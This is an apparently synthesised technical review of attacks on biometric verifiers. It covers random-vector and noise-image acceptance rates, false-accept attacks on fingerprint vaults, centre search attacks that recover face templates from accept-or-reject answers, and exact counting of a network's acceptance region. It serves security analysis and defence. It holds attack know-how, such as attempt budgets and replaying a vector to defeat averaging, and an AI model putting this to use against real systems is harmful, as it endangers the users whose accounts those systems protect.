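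Image quality affects the other row of the table. *Iris Recognition* (2020) reports that the effective number of independent bits fell smoothly from at least 536 to 123 as image resolution was reduced. At the same threshold of 0.32, this would raise the bound for other people's irises from about 4 × 10^−16 to 3 × 10^−4, a factor of roughly a trillion. The bound for random bits would not change if the code kept its length, so the matcher could become much worse at telling people apart without helping the random attacker.

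### Cosine matching and the direction of noise

Many face and voice systems compare feature vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The acceptance region is then a cone around the template. If the attacker submits a uniformly random direction in d dimensions, the probability that its cosine with the template is at least t is at most

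exp(−d t²/2), for t between 0 and 1.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosines average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.044 for 512 features. With 512 features, the probability that a random direction's cosine with a stored template exceeds the threshold is at most 4 × 10^−5 for a threshold of 0.2, 1 × 10^−10 for 0.3 and 2 × 10^−28 for 0.5. If a system with a threshold of 0.3 had a false positive rate of 0.1%, an impostor's face would be at least ten million times as likely to succeed as a random direction.

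However, a uniformly random vector from the unit cube is not a random direction. All of its features are positive, so it always points into the same corner of the space. With many features, its cosine with the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) is close to

(d/2) / (√(d/3) × √d) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87,

because its features average 1/2 and their squares average 1/3. Its cosine with a template v is then about 0.87 times the cosine between v and the all-ones vector.

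Rescaling features to run from 0 to 1 can completely undo this protection, because it moves every template and every random vector into one corner of the space. Suppose a template's 512 features average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its cosine with the all-ones vector is about 0.96, so random vectors from the unit cube score about 0.83 ± 0.01 against it. A threshold of 0.9 would reject practically all of them, while a threshold of 0.8 would accept practically all of them. Whether the cone bound applies therefore depends on how the features are preprocessed. Features that take both signs and average about zero don't have this problem.

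Zhao and colleagues tested a cosine matcher on simulated data. They generated 50 users with 50 normally distributed features each, used the average of each user's training samples as the template, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The matcher had an AR near zero, unlike the two support vector machines and the random forest they trained on the same kind of data, but it also had a higher EER.

A likely explanation for this low AR is that the simulated users resemble each other much more than they resemble noise. The cone bound doesn't explain it, since both the simulated features and the noise are mostly positive. Zhao and colleagues drew the feature means from a distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05, which gives noise from the cube a cosine of about 0.83 with a typical template and two users' templates a cosine of about 0.97. Any threshold that separates the users therefore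 has to be far above the cosine for noise. This would also explain why the matcher's error rates changed so rapidly over a small range of thresholds that Zhao and colleagues needed 1,000 threshold steps instead of their usual 100.

The simulation shows that a matcher can reject noise that learned classifiers accept. It is weak evidence that this protection must reduce accuracy, because the simulated matcher weights every feature equally and does not use other users' samples, so it would probably make more errors than classifiers that do use them. A face system can instead train its feature extractor so that distance separates people, as FaceNet does. Zhao and colleagues leave further tests of distance-based matchers to future work. They also expect one-class classifiers, which learn only from the target user's samples, to have a small AR if they detect outliers in a similar way.

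### Why real samples make better guesses

The exponential bounds apply to an attacker who knows nothing about the biometric. Samples from people are much better guesses because they cluster in the same small part of the feature space as the templates. The ratio FPR/AR is the average of the impostor density p(x) over the acceptance region, where p is 1 everywhere for uniform noise. A ball around a real template usually lies where p is very large. For the iris code, the two bounds give a ratio of about 6 × 10^51.

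At t = 0.32, someone who submits another person's iris code has a 7 × 10^−8 chance of being accepted, equivalent to guessing about 24 bits. This is far fewer than 2,048 bits, or even 249, because the matcher tolerates so many errors. Durbet and colleagues cite estimates of the information in biometric features of 46 bits for faces, 82 for fingerprints and 249 for irises. These estimates leave out the matcher's tolerance, so they are not the number of bits an attacker has to guess.

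*Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (Durbet and Lafourcade, 2024) accordingly describes the FMR as the probability that a random *biometric* input matches a stored template. An attacker using such inputs needs about 1/FMR attempts on average to match a given user, and fewer if matching any enrolled user is enough. The two older forecasts for the random-input attacker are therefore both roughly right for distance-based matchers, but one applies to attackers who submit uniform noise, which almost never succeeds, and the other to attackers who submit samples from people, which succeed at the FMR.

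The attacker may not need a collection of real samples. Durbet and Lafourcade point to programs that generate synthetic fingerprints, such as SFinGe and PrintsGAN, and to DCFace, which generates faces. Developers built these programs to produce data for training and testing, but an attacker could use the output as guesses. A generator's success rate will equal the FMR only to the extent that its samples are distributed like those of real people. A generator that produced mostly average-looking faces might do better against average-looking users and worse against everyone else.

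Some system designers state that their systems' security depends on how biometric data are distributed. In *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers*, Bienstock, Escudero and colleagues (2026) present a system that stores only cryptographic hashes derived from users' templates. They assume that biometric data are highly random. Otherwise, they write, an attacker could learn the distribution and bypass the scanner by trying likely values until the system accepted one.

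A secret key can remove this advantage. Some schemes combine the features with a secret, user-specific token to produce the template. Durbet and colleagues argue that one can treat the resulting templates as uniformly distributed. An attacker who lacks the token cannot turn a photograph into a likely template, so real samples should be no better than noise and the ball bound applies again. If the token leaks, the attacker can transform samples just as the system does.

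### False-accept attacks on fingerprint vaults

*Attacks and Countermeasures in Fingerprint Based Biometric Cryptosystems* (Tams, 2018) compares guessing with and without real samples on the fuzzy vault, a scheme for protecting stored fingerprints. The vault hides between 18 and 24 of a finger's minutiae (points where a ridge ends or splits) among random decoys, for a total of 224 points. The genuine points all lie on a secret polynomial, and any k of them are enough to recover it. A second print of the same finger opens the vault because it picks out mostly genuine points. Like a matcher that accepts any input within a set distance of a template, the vault accepts only inputs that closely resemble the enrolled sample, although it uses a different rule.

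An attacker with a stolen vault and no fingerprints can pick k of its points at random, compute the polynomial through them and check it against a stored hash. In a *false-accept attack*, the attacker tries other people's fingerprints instead. Tams measured the error rates and decoding times on a public database of 100 fingers. The last two columns below follow from those measurements and the size of the vault, assuming it contains the full 24 genuine points.

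| k | Genuine attempts accepted | False acceptance rate | Average time to a false acceptance | Average number of random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86.5% | 3.87% | 2 seconds | 15 million |
| 8 | 80.8% | 1.63% | 9 seconds | 190 million |
| 9 | 74.6% | 0.56% | 35 seconds | 2.5 billion |
| 10 | 67.5% | 0.16% | 2.5 minutes | 36 billion |
| 11 | 58.9% | 0.10% | 4 minutes | 560 billion |

At k = 9, random picking would have to test about 70 million combinations a second to be as fast as trying fingerprints. Raising k from 7 to 11 multiplies the work of random picking by nearly 40,000 but the time for a false-accept attack by only about 120, and it makes many more genuine attempts fail. With k = 12, Tams observed no false acceptances in a few thousand comparisons, which are too few to rule out a false acceptance rate of a few in ten thousand. The vault also accepted only about half of the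 genuine attempts at that setting.

Tams concludes that false-accept attacks are much easier than brute force and that a single finger is not enough to secure a fingerprint vault. The attack works against other authentication systems with almost no changes, because the expected time it takes depends only on the false acceptance rate and the time per attempt. An attacker who has stolen a vault can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, while an online verifier can limit the number of attempts.

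### What a first accepted input gives away

Finding a first accepted input by random guessing is exponentially hard, but an attacker who has one can exploit the simple shape of the acceptance region, which is a ball centred on the template. Pagnin and colleagues proved that the attacker can then find the template with a number of attempts that grows only linearly with n. They call this a *centre search attack*.

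Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, demonstrated an attack of this kind on face recognition, using only accept-or-reject answers. In outline, the attacker tries feature vectors from other people's faces until the system accepts one, then locates points on the boundary of the acceptance region and calculates the centre from them. For a matcher based on Euclidean distance, the average number of attempts is about

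1/FMR + P(d + 1).

Here d is the length of the feature vector, and d + 1 is the number of boundary points needed to determine the centre of a ball in d dimensions. P is the number of answers the attacker uses to locate each boundary point. Each answer halves the uncertainty about the point's position, so the 20 answers that Rahimi and colleagues used reduce it by a factor of about a million. Cosine matching needs one fewer boundary point, so the total is 1/FMR + Pd.

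With d = 512, P = 20 and an FMR of 0.1%, the Euclidean formula gives 1,000 + 10,260 = 11,260 attempts, and less than a tenth of them go to getting the first acceptance. If the attacker could start only from random directions, the first term would be 1/AR, which is at least 10 billion for a cosine threshold of 0.3, and the attack would in practice never reach its second stage.

Rahimi and colleagues tested the attack with two feature extractors, ArcFace and FaceNet, on two public photo datasets, with 300 target users from each. They counted a template as recovered if the error was below 1% of the matching threshold, and recovered between 97.6% and 100% of the templates, depending on the setting. They reduced the number of attempts to about 2,000 by using a model that generates realistic faces to narrow down the candidates. Encrypting the templates does not prevent the attack, because the attack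 relies only on the system's answers.

A simpler method, tried for comparison, averaged all the vectors from other people that the system had accepted. It recovered at most 4% of templates in any setting. Averaging would work if these vectors were spread evenly around the template, but they cluster on some sides of it and leave others empty. Samples from people are therefore far from uniform even inside the ball.

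The attack is demanding because the attacker has to submit feature vectors directly, run the same feature extractor as the system and make thousands of attempts against one account. Rahimi and colleagues therefore suggest strict limits on attempts and monitoring for series of inputs that move progressively closer to the boundary. A lockout after five failures would interrupt the attack early, probably before the first acceptance, because at an FMR of 0.1% there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of five faces from other people would be accepted.

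## Experiments on rebuilt face, voice, gait and touch systems

For a distance-based matcher, the threshold and the number of features are enough to bound the acceptance volume (AR). A learned classifier's acceptance region is usually too irregular for such a bound, so a developer has to measure its volume. Zhao and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on each of four data sets and measured the AR of the resulting 16 verifiers. In nine of them, the average AR was higher than the average false positive rate (FPR).

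### Data sets, classifiers and procedure

All four data sets were public.

| Trait | Source | Users | Samples per user (mean ± standard deviation) | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | Smartphone activity recordings | 30 | 343 ± 35 | 562 |
| Touch | UMDAA-02 | 35 | 3,667 ± 3,012 | 27 |
| Face | CASIA-WebFace, the 100 people with most photos | 100 | 447 ± 103 | 512 |
| Voice | VoxCeleb2, test portion | 118 | 406 ± 87 | 1,024 |

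The touch data are the closest to everyday use, because they record every touch people made on phones lent to them for a prolonged period. Zhao and colleagues kept only touches with more than five recorded positions, to exclude taps, and added four yes-or-no features for the direction of the swipe. The "gait" data come from a project on recognizing activities, so they include sitting and lying down as well as walking and climbing stairs. The type of activity is one of the 562 features.

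The face and voice features come from neural networks that other researchers had already trained. The voice network was designed to compare two recordings by passing each through one of two identical branches. The distance between the branches' outputs indicates whether the speaker is the same. Zhao and colleagues kept one branch and used its output as a feature vector for their classifiers, which replaced the distance comparison.

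They trained these four classifiers:

- A *linear support vector machine* (SVM) places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest samples of either class.
- A *radial SVM* follows the same principle but can draw a curved boundary, because its score depends on how close an input is to particular training examples.
- A *random forest* trains many decision trees, here 100, on different random subsets of the data and uses the share of trees that vote "accept" as its score.
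- A *neural network* passes the features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, ending in one output for "accept" and one for "reject".

Zhao and colleagues followed the same procedure each time. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 across the whole data set, then used 70% of the samples for training and 30% for testing. For each target user, they drew equal numbers of samples from all the other users to make the two classes about the same size. The face data set has an average of 447 photographs per person, so a face classifier trains on about 313 photographs of the target user and about three of each of the 99 other people, and is tested on about 134 more from each class. They then submitted a million uniformly random vectors to the trained classifier and recorded the scores. They did this for every user and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

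They tried 100 thresholds per system and reported FPR and AR at the threshold closest to the equal error rate (EER). At that threshold, the FPR and the false rejection rate (FRR) differed by more than one percentage point in only one of the 16 systems.

The rebuilt systems are about as accurate as the originals where a comparison is possible. The touch random forest has an EER of 0.21, against 0.22 in the original work, which averaged 16 swipes per decision. The voice classifiers' EERs range from 0.02 to 0.12, compared with 0.078 for the original. There is no direct comparison for the face systems, and nobody had previously used the gait data to verify identity across a mixture of activities.

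### Average results

Each cell gives the average FPR followed by the average AR, with the nine cases where AR is higher in bold.

| | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | **0.160 / 0.24** | **0.140 / 0.18** | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.215 / 0.20 |
| Touch | **0.325 / 0.49** | **0.265 / 0.41** | **0.21 / 0.23** | 0.325 / 0.30 |
| Face | **0.050 / 0.15** | 0.040 / 0.01 | **0.03 / 0.78** | **0.095 / 0.10** |
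| Voice | **0.030 / 0.08** | 0.020 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.115 / 0.08 |

The clearest comparison is between the face random forest and the face radial SVM, which used the same photographs and features and have nearly equal FPRs of 0.03 and 0.04. But the forest accepts 78% of random vectors on average, and the SVM about 1%. A developer choosing between them on error rates alone would pick the forest. The voice radial SVM has both the lowest FPR and the lowest AR, so a low FPR can occur with either a high or a low AR.

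In the table, average AR is higher than FPR in nine of the 16 configurations, though one of these differences, the face neural network's 0.10 against 0.095, is within rounding error. In four others (the gait forest, the voice forest and the two radial SVMs for face and voice), AR is a third of the FPR or less. Zhao and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that average AR is higher than the FPR, or at best comparable, in almost every configuration. Still, even some of the lower ARs mean poor security. The voice network's AR of 0.08 is below its FPR, but if every user had that AR, an attacker would need only about 12 attempts on average.

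The averages give less support to the claim that AR is independent of the FPR. The correlation between average AR and average FPR is about 0.91 without the face random forest and 0.40 with it. That one system in 16 was bad enough to make any general rule unsafe. Most of the correlation comes from differences between the data sets. Both rates are high for touch, which is hard for every classifier, and low for voice. Within one data set, the FPR is a poor guide to AR. For both gait and face, the neural network has the highest FPR, but another classifier has the highest AR. A developer choosing a classifier for a given trait therefore learns little about AR from the error rates.

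### Differences between users

It is more plausible that AR and FPR are independent for individual users. Zhao and colleagues plotted each user's AR against the same user's FPR and found no clear relationship in most configurations. The exceptions were the radial SVM and the neural network on face and voice data, where most users' AR was lower than or comparable to their FPR. They judged the plots by eye and did not report correlations.

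Some of the individual results are far worse than the averages:

- In the gait data, a few users had an AR close to 1 with an FPR of about 0.2. The gait neural network looks safe on average, with an AR slightly below its FPR, but it also had users whose AR was much higher.
- In the touch data, more than half of the users had an AR above their FPR, and for some with an FPR of about 0.2 the AR exceeded 0.5.
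- In the voice data, the random forest had one user with an AR close to 1 and an EER of about 0.1. Two others had ARs of about 0.5 and 0.3, with EERs well below 0.1.

The three voice users account for essentially all of their system's average AR. Their ARs add up to about 1.8, which divided by 118 users gives 0.015, compared with 0.01 in the table. Random vectors must therefore almost never succeed against the other 115 users, so the average AR of 0.01 describes hardly anyone in the system.

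This distribution suits an attacker who doesn't care which account they breach. An attacker who knew all 118 usernames and submitted five random vectors to each would expect to get into about 2.8 of the three vulnerable accounts without exceeding a five-attempt lockout. If all 118 users instead had an AR of 0.015, the same 590 attempts would breach about 8.6 accounts. The uneven distribution therefore protects most users but leaves a few with no real protection, and a developer can find those few only by testing each user's classifier.

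In an earlier experiment, which Zhao and colleagues describe among related work, Garcia and colleagues also found that susceptibility varied between people. They submitted random feature vectors to a face system with an FPR of zero and succeeded against one of 16 victims. They drew the features from normal distributions with unstated parameters, so the result does not measure AR.

### Effect of the threshold

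Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and can never raise AR, because a stricter threshold rejects every vector that a more lenient one rejects. But for most of the classifiers, raising it lowered AR very little.

On touch data, the AR curves of both SVMs and the neural network were almost flat over the range of thresholds. The face linear SVM also had a flat curve. On gait data, all the classifiers except the random forest still had an AR well above zero when the threshold was so strict that they rejected nearly all of the user's own samples. In their conference talk, Zhao and colleagues conclude that simply adjusting the threshold is ineffective against this attacker.

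For the linear SVM, geometry offers a likely reason. Its score depends only on the input's distance from a flat boundary. When x is uniformly random on the cube, its position along any fixed direction has a variance of 1/12, however many features there are, and so a standard deviation of about 0.29. If many features contribute to the score, this position is also close to normally distributed, which gives

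AR ≈ Φ(√12 × d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance from the boundary to the centre of the cube, counted as negative if the classifier rejects the centre. An AR of 0.15 means that the boundary passes just 0.30 from the centre, in a cube whose diagonal is 22.6 for 512 features.

Changing the threshold moves the boundary parallel to itself. By this formula, a shift of 0.05 changes AR by at most about 0.07. If the two classes of real samples lie close together on either side of the boundary, the same shift may reject most of the user's samples. To reduce AR to one in a million, the boundary has to be 1.37 from the centre, and the user's samples may be much closer to the centre than that.

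By contrast, the random forest's AR fell steeply as the threshold rose, reaching zero for faces at a strict enough threshold. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trees classify empty regions of the feature space differently because each was trained on a different subset of the data, so few random vectors receive a large majority of the votes.

A simplified calculation shows how steep the fall could be. Suppose each of 100 trees independently accepts a random vector with probability 0.5. At least 47 trees then accept about 76% of the time, but at least 60 accept only about 3%. Raising the threshold from 47 trees to 60 would therefore cut the forest's AR from close to the face system's 0.78 to almost zero. Real trees share training data and are not independent, so the actual curve may be less steep.

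The gait forest's AR is only 0.03 at the EER, a third of its FPR, but it rises well above the FPR at lenient thresholds. A developer who lowered the threshold to reduce false rejections could therefore make one of the better systems vulnerable. An AR measured at the EER applies only to that threshold, and a deployed system will often use another.

### How far the results test the empty-space explanation

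Zhao and colleagues attribute large acceptance regions (ARs) mainly to empty space where training does not penalize the classifier for accepting inputs. They used four different classifiers to test whether large ARs result from the distribution of the training data and not from a weakness of one algorithm.

The explanation is clearly right about where random vectors succeed. The boxes around the face samples of both classes fill only about 10^−55 of the cube, so practically every random vector that a face classifier accepts lies outside them. But the explanation doesn't predict how much of the empty space a classifier will accept. AR ranged from 0.01 to 0.78 on identical face data, so the data cannot be the whole cause.

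How the algorithms rank also depends on the data. The random forest has the highest AR of the four on faces but the lowest on gait and touch. Something about the combination of data and algorithm matters, but real data sets differ in too many ways to show what. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and went on to simulate users whose variability they could control.

### Sampling error

AR can be measured much more precisely than FPR, because random vectors can be generated by the million, while impostor samples must be collected from people. If a classifier accepts none of N independent inputs, the 95% upper limit on its acceptance probability p comes from solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N. If one user's classifier accepted none of a million random vectors, the upper limit on its AR would therefore be about 3 × 10^−6, whereas if it accepted none of 134 impostor photographs,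 the upper limit on its FPR would be 2.2%.

The limits for voice and gait are similar, at 2.4% and 2.9%. For touch, with about 1,100 impostor swipes for an average user, the limit is 0.3%. An observed FPR of 0.03 for a face user would typically mean four false acceptances out of 134, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.008 to 0.075. By contrast, a million vectors are enough to estimate an AR of 0.78 to within 0.001.

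These limits assume that impostor samples are independent, which is optimistic for touch because each of the 34 other people contributes about 32 swipes. The 50 repetitions help if each draws new samples, but they cannot add new people. Averages over all users are more reliable. The face system's average FPR, for example, uses about 13,400 impostor comparisons per repetition. A precise AR is paired with a rough FPR mainly in the per-user plots, where noise in the FPR can hide a weak relationship between the two.

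For the average AR, the number of users is a more serious limitation than the number of vectors. Three of the 118 voice users (2.5%) were vulnerable to the random forest's errors. With so few users, the true share in the population they represent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 7%, and submitting a billion vectors to each classifier would not narrow this range. The gait data had only 30 users, so a weakness that affected one person in 20 would have had about a 21% chance of not appearing.

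Rounding can also hide vulnerable users. The voice radial SVM's average AR, reported as 0.00, could be anything below 0.005. With 118 users, that average could include one person with an AR of almost 0.59 if everyone else's were zero. Reporting the highest AR alongside the average would show whether there is such a user.

Fewer vectors would be enough for most purposes. If a model accepts none of 10,000 random vectors, that puts its AR below 0.03%, and an attacker with five attempts would have at most about a 0.15% chance of entry. Of two later tests, *iCTGAN* (2022) used a million random vectors on gait, and *GANTouch* (2022) used 10,000 per model on touch.

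### Exact counting and its difficulty

Calculating AR exactly from the classifier's parameters would avoid the uncertainty that sampling leaves. This is easy for a single decision tree, because each leaf covers a box and AR is the total volume of the boxes labeled "accept". For neural networks, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved that the corresponding counting problem is #P-complete.

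NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many combinations satisfy the formula. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in #P. A fast exact method for any #P-complete problem would solve every problem in NP quickly, proving that P = NP.

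Marzari and colleagues study the problem of counting the inputs for which a network violates a safety requirement. They divide the continuous input space into a fine grid to make the count finite. If the requirement is "reject everything in the unit cube", every accepted input is a violation, and the share of violating inputs, which they call the *violation rate*, is AR. Their proof converts a logical formula into a network whose violating inputs correspond one-to-one to the combinations of truth values that satisfy the formula. Counting the violating inputs therefore also counts the satisfying combinations, a problem already known to be #P-complete.

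Their exact algorithm repeatedly divides the input space. For each box, a verification program checks whether the box contains any accepted input and whether it contains any rejected one. If it contains only one kind, the whole box gets that label. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way. AR is the total volume of the accepted boxes. In a small worked example with two inputs and a grid of 10,201 points, the algorithm finds 8,951 violations, or 87.7%.

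Computing time rises quickly with the number of inputs. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took between three and four hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five. The smallest of Zhao and colleagues' data sets, touch, has 27 features. Cutting each feature's range in half once would produce 134 million boxes for touch and about 10^154 for faces.

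Marzari and colleagues therefore also propose an approximate method, CountingProVe:

1. Sample some violating inputs and cut the space at their median along one feature, so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Choose one side at random, discard the other, and repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
3. Scale the count back up, doubling it for every cut, and reduce the result slightly by a factor of 2^−β.
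4. Repeat the whole process t times and keep the lowest estimate as a lower limit.

The estimate's average is 2^−β times the true rate, even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, so one run overestimates the true rate with probability below 2^−β. The probability that all t runs overestimate it is below 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this bound is 2^−7, so the lower limit is correct with probability above 99%. Applying the same method to the inputs that satisfy the requirement gives an upper limit.

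On networks of the same size, CountingProVe took about two hours with five inputs and five hours with ten. It took about four hours each on networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers use as a standard test. The resulting intervals were 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points wide.

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a different approximation, ProVe. It passes a box of inputs through the network at once and calculates limits for the output. In one example, inputs between 0 and 1 can only produce outputs between −5 and 9, which proves that the output never exceeds 10 but leaves open whether it can exceed 5. ProVe cuts undecided boxes into smaller ones, which have tighter limits, and stops at a set precision. It overestimates the violating region, so for a verifier it would err on the safe side.

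For AR, plain sampling does better than either method. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million uniform random vectors are enough to estimate AR to within 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence, whatever the classifier and however many features it has. CountingProVe's guarantee is also probabilistic, and its intervals are several times wider. Sampling also works without access to the classifier's parameters. A verifier can therefore be tested against random inputs even though exact counting is infeasible at this scale.

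Formal methods are more useful for finding accepted regions that are too small to sample. Corsi and colleagues found that the inputs on which their agents failed could be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing would probably miss. An attacker who submits uniform noise would also miss them, but one who searches deliberately might find them.

### Design choices that affect the measured rates

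Several of the choices in Zhao and colleagues' experiments probably influenced the AR they measured, and not all in the same direction.

They trained on balanced classes, although a real service could use far more samples from other people than from the target user. They expect that extra negative samples might reduce AR, but warn that unbalanced data can bias a classifier toward rejection and make its accuracy misleadingly high. In their talk, they list unbalanced data among the open questions. Their choice of test impostors probably had the opposite effect on AR from balancing the classes. They trained the classifier on other samples from the same impostors, which improves the EER and probably also lowers AR by adding variety to the negative class.

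AR also depends on how the developer scales the features. Suppose a classifier uses one feature and accepts values above 0.6, so that AR is 0.4. If the user had supplied a single outlier at twice the normal maximum, rescaling would have squeezed all the ordinary values into the lower half of the range. The same boundary would then be at 0.3 and AR would be 0.7, although the classifier would still accept and reject the same people. For some features, uniform noise also includes values that no real sample could have. A swipe's four direction features are always 0 or 1, so a touch verifier that checked for this would reject practically every random vector before classifying it. An attacker who knew about the check could easily get past it.

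Each decision in the experiments uses one sample, whereas touch and gait systems often average several. If the device does the averaging and submits only the result, the attack is unaffected because the attacker still submits one random vector. If the server averages 16 separate vectors, independent noise tends to cancel out and the average moves close to the centre of the cube. For a linear SVM, the formula above becomes Φ(√12 × √16 × d), and an AR of 0.15 falls to about 0.00002. But the attacker would almost certainly succeed in impersonating a user whose AR was 0.85. The attacker can also undo the averaging by sending the same random vector 16 times, unless the server refuses repeats.

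Zhao and colleagues did not test systems that assign each input to one of n enrolled users, but they expect AR to fall in proportion to the number of users. If such a system always chooses exactly one user, the ARs add up to 1, so their average is exactly 1/n, or 0.01 for 100 users. However, a random vector is then always accepted as some user, and some users may have larger ARs than others.

Finally, the feature extractors and the way they are used date from before 2020. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that many state-of-the-art face systems use cosine matching and do not train a classifier for each user. According to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), speaker verification works in much the same way, with newer extractors such as ECAPA-TDNN and WavLM. The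 geometric bounds for distance-based matchers are a better guide to these systems than the 16 results from 2020, if the features include both positive and negative values and average about zero.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the uniform-vector test on current face or voice features, with or without a classifier for each user. The nearest recent work is the attack in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026), which recovers face templates from accept-or-reject answers. The attack assumes that the attacker can submit arbitrary feature vectors, which the paper describes as a common assumption in research on encrypted templates. But the attack starts from real faces, so it does not measure how often uniform noise would succeed. A developer who trains a separate classifier for each user on today's features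 would have to measure AR again.

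## Random images and swipes submitted before feature extraction

Random images and swipes submitted through a raw-input interface succeed at the raw acceptance rate (RAR). This rate depends on where the feature extractor maps the inputs, and it can be far above or below AR. Zhao and colleagues measured RAR for their touch and face systems, but not for gait or voice.

### Simulated swipes and noise images

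For touch, Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 random time series with a continuous autoregressive process, in which each value depends on earlier values plus a random disturbance. Each series had between 30 and 200 data points and lasted between 0.5 and 2 seconds. They scaled the values to the sensor's range, such as 0 to 1,980 for horizontal position, and extracted the same 27 features they extracted from real swipes.

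For faces, Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 images of 160 by 160 pixels with uniformly random colours and passed them through FaceNet, the network that had produced the features of the real photographs. Other software normally crops and aligns pictures around a face before FaceNet receives them. The researchers skipped this step because the random images contained no faces.

Both tests rescaled the features using the minimum and maximum values from real users. A feature of a noise image can therefore fall below 0 or above 1, whereas AR counts only points inside the unit cube.

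The table gives all three rates at the threshold closest to the EER, with RAR in bold where it is higher than the FPR.

| System | FPR | AR | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, linear SVM | 0.325 | 0.49 | **0.45** |
| Touch, radial SVM | 0.265 | 0.41 | **0.40** |
| Touch, random forest | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Touch, neural network | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Face, linear SVM | 0.050 | 0.15 | **0.12** |
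| Face, radial SVM | 0.040 | 0.01 | **0.09** |
| Face, random forest | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Face, neural network | 0.095 | 0.10 | **0.10** |

RAR is higher than FPR in five of the eight systems, although the difference for the face neural network is within rounding error. On touch data, RAR is within 0.05 of AR for every classifier. On face data, the random forest is the worst of the four classifiers against random vectors but the best against noise images, while the radial SVM accepts about nine times as many noise images as random vectors. A developer who measured only AR would have ruled out the random forest, even for a service that accepts only images.

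The face systems' RAR changed with the threshold much as the FPR did. A stricter threshold may therefore give real protection against noise images, even for the linear SVM, whose AR hardly changed.

### How a tiny region can produce a high acceptance rate

The smallest box that contains the features of all the face noise images fills less than 5 × 10^−390 of the cube, so uniformly random vectors almost never land in it. If a classifier rejected everything in this box and then, after retraining, accepted everything in it, RAR would rise from 0 to 1, because every noise image lands in the box. AR would rise by less than 5 × 10^−390, which is too small for any test with random vectors to detect.

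Although the box's volume is small, it spans about 17% of the range of each of the 512 features. The simulated swipes fill less than 2.6 × 10^−6 of the touch feature space, which corresponds to about 62% of the range of each of 27 features. This wider spread may be why RAR and AR agree for touch, since the swipes sample the classifier's decisions in many different places. But the agreement comes from one data set and one way of generating swipes. For instance, if Zhao and colleagues stretched each series separately, every simulated swipe ran the full width of the screen, which few real ones do.

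The face noise is probably so compact that each user's classifier gives nearly all of it the same label. If each feature is roughly normally distributed, 100,000 samples span nearly nine standard deviations, so a span of 0.17 implies a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the features also vary independently, the noise has this standard deviation in every direction, compared with 0.29 for uniformly random vectors. A flat boundary would then have to pass within about 0.04 of the centre of the noise to divide it appreciably. Correlated features would spread the noise further in some directions.

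On this reading, the linear SVM's average RAR of 0.12 means that the classifiers for about 12 of the 100 users accept almost any noise image, and the rest accept almost none. We cannot confirm this from the published RARs, which are averages over users. However, the distribution of RARs across users matters for lockouts. An attacker who sent one noise image to each account would expect to enter 12 of them, and four more attempts per account would add almost nothing. If every user instead had an RAR of 0.12, five attempts per account would open about 47 accounts.

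Zhao and colleagues also compared the noise box with the boxes around real users' samples. The target user's box had an average volume of about 7 × 10^−94. Only one other user's box overlapped the noise box, with an overlap volume of about 8 × 10^−407. They conclude that noise images succeed because the training data contain nothing from the noise box, so their remedy adds features of random raw inputs to the negative class.

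The lack of overlap is weaker evidence of distance than these exponents suggest. Two boxes don't overlap if their ranges are separate in even one of the 512 features, and the average user's box spans about 66% of a typical feature's range. Noise may therefore differ clearly from a user's photographs in a few features and resemble them in the rest. A boundary that leaves some room around the user's samples could easily include the noise.

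### Where unrecognizable images land in face embeddings

Uniform noise images are nearly identical at the scale of a face. The average brightness of a 16 by 16 patch of random pixels has a standard deviation of less than 2% of the full range, so every image is an even grey with fine grain. A network that combines information over large areas therefore has little basis for producing different embeddings (feature vectors) for these images.

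Research on damaged photographs supports the idea that unrecognisable images have similar embeddings. In *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, Shi and Jain (2019) took one clear photograph of each person in a public data set and added increasing amounts of blur, occlusion or random noise. The cosine similarity between a damaged image and its original fell towards 0, while the similarity between damaged images of different people rose towards 1. They call the part of the embedding space that receives such images a "dark space".

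In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) damaged a tenth of a set of 10,000 faces and ran a clustering algorithm on the embeddings. Blurred, rotated, covered and low-resolution faces of different people formed a single cluster, more than a hundred times larger than any other. The researchers had expected unrecognizable faces to scatter along the boundaries between identities. A similar cluster appeared among naturally poor-quality images, and in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) found one in very low-resolution photographs.

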